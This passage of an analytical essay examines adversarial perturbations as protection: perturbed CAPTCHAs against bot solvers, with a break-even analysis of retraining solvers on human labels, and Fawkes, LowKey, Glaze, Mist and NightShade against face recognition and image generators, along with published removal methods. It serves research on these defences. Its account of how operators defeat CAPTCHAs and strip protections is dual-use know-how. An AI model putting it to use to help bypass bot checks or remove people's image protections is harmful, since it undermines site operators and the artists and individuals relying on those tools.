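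The CAPTCHA maker has an unlimited supply of labelled data, which Osadchy and colleagues counted as an advantage, but that data doesn't reveal which network the solver's operator trained or how. The operator lacks only labels, which are easier to get. According to *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), human-solved challenges cost $1 to $4 per thousand, while nobody sells the parameters of a private solver.

### Using wrong answers against the bot

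Frequent failures draw attention to a solver. Suppose a site blocks any visitor who gives three wrong answers in a row. If answers are independent, a bot that passes 7% of challenges has an 80% chance (0.93³) of being blocked after its first three, compared with 0.3% for a person who passes 85.5%.

This rule is easy to apply and effective against a solver that the perturbation still fools. But a retrained solver that passes 43% of challenges fails three in a row only 19% of the time. Its remaining mistakes may also look more like a person's, since it learned from answers that people typed.

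Penalties for failure also give operators more reason to retrain. If an operator loses an IP address or a half-finished account with every wrong answer, a better solver prevents some of those losses as well as passing more challenges. Penalties therefore help the site most against operators who can't retrain.

### What 100,000 labels are worth

Suppose an operator tries the solver on every challenge and buys a human-solved pass whenever it fails. Suppose also that a label costs as much as a pass. Training on 100,000 labelled challenges raised the solver's success rate from 7% to 43% in the offline test, so it saves 0.36 passes per attempt. The labels pay for themselves after

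100,000 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 278,000 attempts

The price doesn't affect how quickly retraining pays for itself, because the operator pays that price for each label and saves it on each pass. Shi, Ji and colleagues' site reported between 100,000 and 1,000,000 attacks a day. If one operator made them all, retraining would pay for itself in about seven hours to three days.

More generally, the number of attempts is

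N = (L·c + F) / ((s₁ − s₀)·p)

where L is the number of labels, c the price of one, F the cost of computing time and engineering, p the price of a human pass, and s₀ and s₁ the success rates before and after retraining. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Attempts needed | At 1,000,000 a day | At 100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 278,000 | 7 hours | 2.8 days |
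| 10,000 labels have the same effect | 28,000 | 40 minutes | 7 hours |
| Each failure also costs as much as a human pass | 139,000 | 3 hours | 1.4 days |
| The solver starts at 13%, as after the maker's update | 333,000 | 8 hours | 3.3 days |
| The solver only reaches 20% | 769,000 | 18 hours | 7.7 days |
| Three people label every challenge | 833,000 | 20 hours | 8.3 days |
| Training costs another $1,000, and passes cost $2 per thousand | 1,667,000 | 40 hours | 17 days |

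The $1,000 matters more than any of the other changes, because it would buy 500,000 human passes. An operator who has to hire someone to retrain the solver could wait much longer for the investment to pay off. But the example does not count the passes (up to 100,000) that the operator gets by submitting the workers' answers to the site.

If the maker renews the perturbation every week and nothing the solver learned carries over, the operator has to recover the cost within seven days, which takes about 40,000 attempts a day. If collecting the labels and retraining use up one of those days, it takes about 46,000. A large operator would still retrain, because its success rate would be 13% on the first day and 43% on the other six, for a weekly average of 39%.

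If the perturbation is renewed daily and retraining takes a day, the new solver is ready just as the perturbation it learned goes out of use. More traffic doesn't help, and the operator stays at around 13% unless retraining gets faster. A hundred people who each need ten seconds per label could produce 100,000 labels in under three hours, so most of the delay would come from training.

The number of operators matters as much as the speed. If 100 equally large operators share the traffic, each needs between 28 and 278 days to recover the cost of retraining, and if 1,000 share it, between nine months and almost eight years. With weekly renewal, at most 25 equal operators could retrain profitably at a million attacks a day, and at most two at 100,000. An operator with 1,000 attempts a day would save 2,520 passes in a week, so retraining would be worthwhile only if 2,520 labels brought the same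 improvement.

That protection disappears when small operators use the same service. *Broken Gates* (2026) describes commercial solving services that combine human workers with automatic solvers, so their customers need no knowledge of machine learning. It cites evidence that AI-powered solvers rival human workers at the major providers, and that the services adapt to new types of challenge. A service can spread the cost of one retrained solver over all its customers. The break-even point then depends on the service's total traffic on the scheme, however small each customer is.

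The price of human passes also limits how much any perturbation can cost an operator. Live bots passed 76% of ordinary text challenges, so an operator would buy human passes for the other 24%. If a perturbation stopped every automated solver, the operator would need human passes for all challenges, and passing 10,000 would cost $10 to $40 instead of $2.40 to $9.60.

General models don't lower this ceiling yet, at least at the published prices. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports that Halligan, a solver that works on many types of puzzle, costs 2.4 cents per challenge and succeeds 60.7% of the time. That is about 4 cents per solved challenge, 10 to 40 times the human price.

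### Photographs altered against face recognition

People have used the same kind of perturbation to protect photographs of themselves. Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago, alters a person's pictures before they go online. If a company collects the pictures and trains a model on them, the model should learn misleading features and then fail to recognise the person in an ordinary photograph. Another tool, LowKey, works on the same principle. This is called data poisoning because the perturbation enters the training data, whereas in a CAPTCHA it is in the image that the solver has to read.

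Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, they altered all of one celebrity's training pictures. A standard recognition model then misidentified that person in 55% to 77% of new pictures, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people without protection.

The trainer could respond without knowing how the tools worked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on pictures of half the celebrities and trained the model to recognise the altered and unaltered versions as the same person. The error rate for people who used the tools then fell to the same level as everyone else's. A separate network detected altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company could also discard them.

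An operator trying to solve a CAPTCHA can't always copy this step, because a site can keep its perturbation program on its own servers. Fawkes and LowKey have to be public so that the people they protect can run them. But the CAPTCHA challenges are public too, and the operator can use human labels for them in place of the program.

More surprisingly, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a trainer could succeed by waiting for newer models. Version 1.0 of Fawkes, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on the recognition model it targeted, but failed against MagFace, a model from the previous month. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed against a recogniser the researchers built from CLIP, which OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey. They found the same pattern outside face recognition, where perturbations computed on four leading image networks of 2015 also fooled other networks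 of that time but had almost no effect on much later ones.

This also applies to a CAPTCHA maker who never replaces the substitute model. The perturbation can stop fooling solvers because their operators download newer networks, even if no operator ever studies it.

Releasing a better tool doesn't protect people whose older photographs a company can already recognize. Faces change slowly, so the company can keep using the old pictures and ignore the new ones. When a person had altered half of their pictures with the first version of Fawkes and half with version 1.0, the targeted model's error rate was only 6%. A single unaltered picture also greatly weakened the protection.

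The developers of Fawkes had expected a longer contest. Before this criticism appeared, Ben Zhao told the University of Chicago's computer science department that there might be short-term countermeasures but that such tools would still play a significant role. The university later described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" between Fawkes and Microsoft's face-recognition service. Emily Wenger, another developer, was more cautious and told the Chicago Maroon that media coverage had inflated people's expectations.

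Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject the idea of an arms race because users can't change a picture that a company has already copied. Their tests used curated pictures and protected only one person at a time, which may have made the trainer's task easier, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on those conditions.

### Artworks altered against image generators

Artists face the same problem with image generators. A forger can fine-tune a generator on a few of an artist's pictures and produce new ones in that style. Glaze, also from the University of Chicago, perturbs the artwork so that a generator fine-tuned on it learns a different style.

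In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They fine-tuned an image generator on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, then used it to produce images of ten new subjects per artist, imitating the artist's style. Five people compared each image with one from a generator trained on the unprotected originals. If they preferred the image from the generator trained on protected art half of the time, the protection had no measurable effect.

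The most effective removal method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to the picture and then runs it through a model made for enlarging noisy images. It works much like diffusion purification. For each of the three protection tools, people preferred the resulting forgeries more than 40% of the time for the median artist. All the software this method needs already existed when the protections came out.

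Even when nobody tried to remove it, Glaze did worse than its developers had reported. People preferred 30% of those forgeries, while the original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning program. A maker who tests a perturbation only against its own solver could therefore overestimate how well the perturbation works against others.

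In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the developers tested an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, and found several limitations, including little effect on artists who weren't already well represented in the generator's training data. Noisy upscaling doesn't share that limitation. It succeeded 43.5% of the time for contemporary artists and 42.2% for famous historical ones.

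Glaze's developers confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on the first version, but replied that it also destroys detail, especially in faces and textured or high-contrast art. They released version 2.1 to resist the method and said that artists could protect their pictures again. They also dispute the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none, noting that virus scanners and spam filters remain useful although attackers sometimes get past them. On the Glaze website, they concede that the tool is not a permanent solution, citing Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, and say they keep its code closed to make adaptive attacks harder.

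Closed code didn't prevent the next attack, because anyone who can run a tool can produce examples of its output. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) used such examples to train a program that recognises a perturbation and subtracts it. The program detected 99.98% of pictures protected by NightShade, a tool meant to corrupt a generator's training, and flagged no clean ones. It also worked on Glaze. According to the project's page, people had downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times. The researchers say they want to help develop better protection.

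Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) report in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* that LightShed is less reliable on Mist. In over 85% of pairs, participants preferred pictures that a generator had made from unprotected images to pictures it had made from images cleaned by LightShed. A simpler method worked better, in which they gave the protected image to a general image-editing model with an instruction such as "Denoise the image". This weakened or removed six kinds of protection without training on any of them.

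Pleimling and colleagues also tested a protector who expects the images to be cleaned. For UnGANable, which protects photographs of faces from manipulation, they put an image-editing model into the loop that computes the perturbation. The protection then survived cleaning on only about three of the 17 images tested (17%), and the optimisation stopped improving after four rounds. Zhang and colleagues had used the same idea successfully against a blur and a threshold, but a large generative model is evidently much harder to plan for. Pleimling and colleagues didn't test CAPTCHAs. If the result carries over, a solver's operator could clean a new perturbation on the first day, without waiting for labels.

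They see some promise in low-frequency perturbations, which Terada and colleagues had tried on CAPTCHAs. A low-frequency watermark withstood the image-editing models fairly well, but cropping the picture by 0.7% destroyed the watermark.

### How long the protection has to last

With all these tools, the protector must commit to a perturbation before the other side acts. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective perturbations, describes protectors throughout the field embedding the signal before they release the image. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) adds that the protector optimises the perturbation for one model, while the other side can purify the image and switch to a different model. A CAPTCHA maker is in the same position when it serves a challenge.

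A perturbed photograph or painting stays online or in somebody's collection, so the perturbation has to withstand every model built in the following decades. Hönig and colleagues point out that version 2.1 of Glaze doesn't protect copies that people downloaded earlier. By contrast, a CAPTCHA challenge expires within minutes, and learning to read it later doesn't change the site's decision.

The Glaze developers' comparison with spam filters therefore fits CAPTCHAs better than art. A CAPTCHA maker can change the perturbation before the next visitor arrives, just as the owner of a spam filter can update it before the next message. The maker also sees visitors' answers and can notice when more suspected bots start to pass. Someone who uses Fawkes will probably never learn whether a company's model recognises them.

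Because each challenge is short-lived, a busy site has to produce new ones all day and show them to anyone who asks. This gives a solver's operator a steady supply of examples, far more than the few dozen pictures an artist might publish. If the site keeps the same perturbation for a year, solvers will have trained on earlier challenges, and new ones will be hardly better protected than an old photograph.
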